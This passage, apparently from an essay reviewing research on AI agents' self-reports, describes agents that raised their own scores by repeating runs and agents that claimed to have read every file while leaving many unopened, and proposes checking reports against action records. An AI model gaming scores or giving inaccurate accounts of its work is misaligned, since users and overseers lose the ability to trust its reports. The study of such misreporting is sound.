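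Owen and Bye can't say how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. If it was confusion or incoherence, the reports would be partly a failure of self-assessment. But comments in the agents' reasoning show that they had some of the relevant knowledge, so better self-knowledge alone would not have made the reports accurate. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind in their agents, which replaced their more marketable claims with negative results. One difference is that Epoch AI's agents had to beat a numerical score and could raise their own score by repeating runs, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to satisfy reviewers.

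Omissions also occur in much simpler work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents and compared their reports with the records of what they had done. In two thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four fifths of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in the runs with these misleading reports as in the runs where they opened every file.

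An agent can report which files it opened without knowing the limits of its ability, since its own record contains the answer. A program can check the report against that record, even when nobody can judge the quality of the agent's work. Developers could therefore give an agent feedback on its reports about its work where they can't give feedback on the work itself. An agent trained this way might report that it had read only 30 of a company's 50 contracts before advising on a merger, and its user would know not to rely on the advice. If it had read all 50, the user would still not know whether the advice was good.
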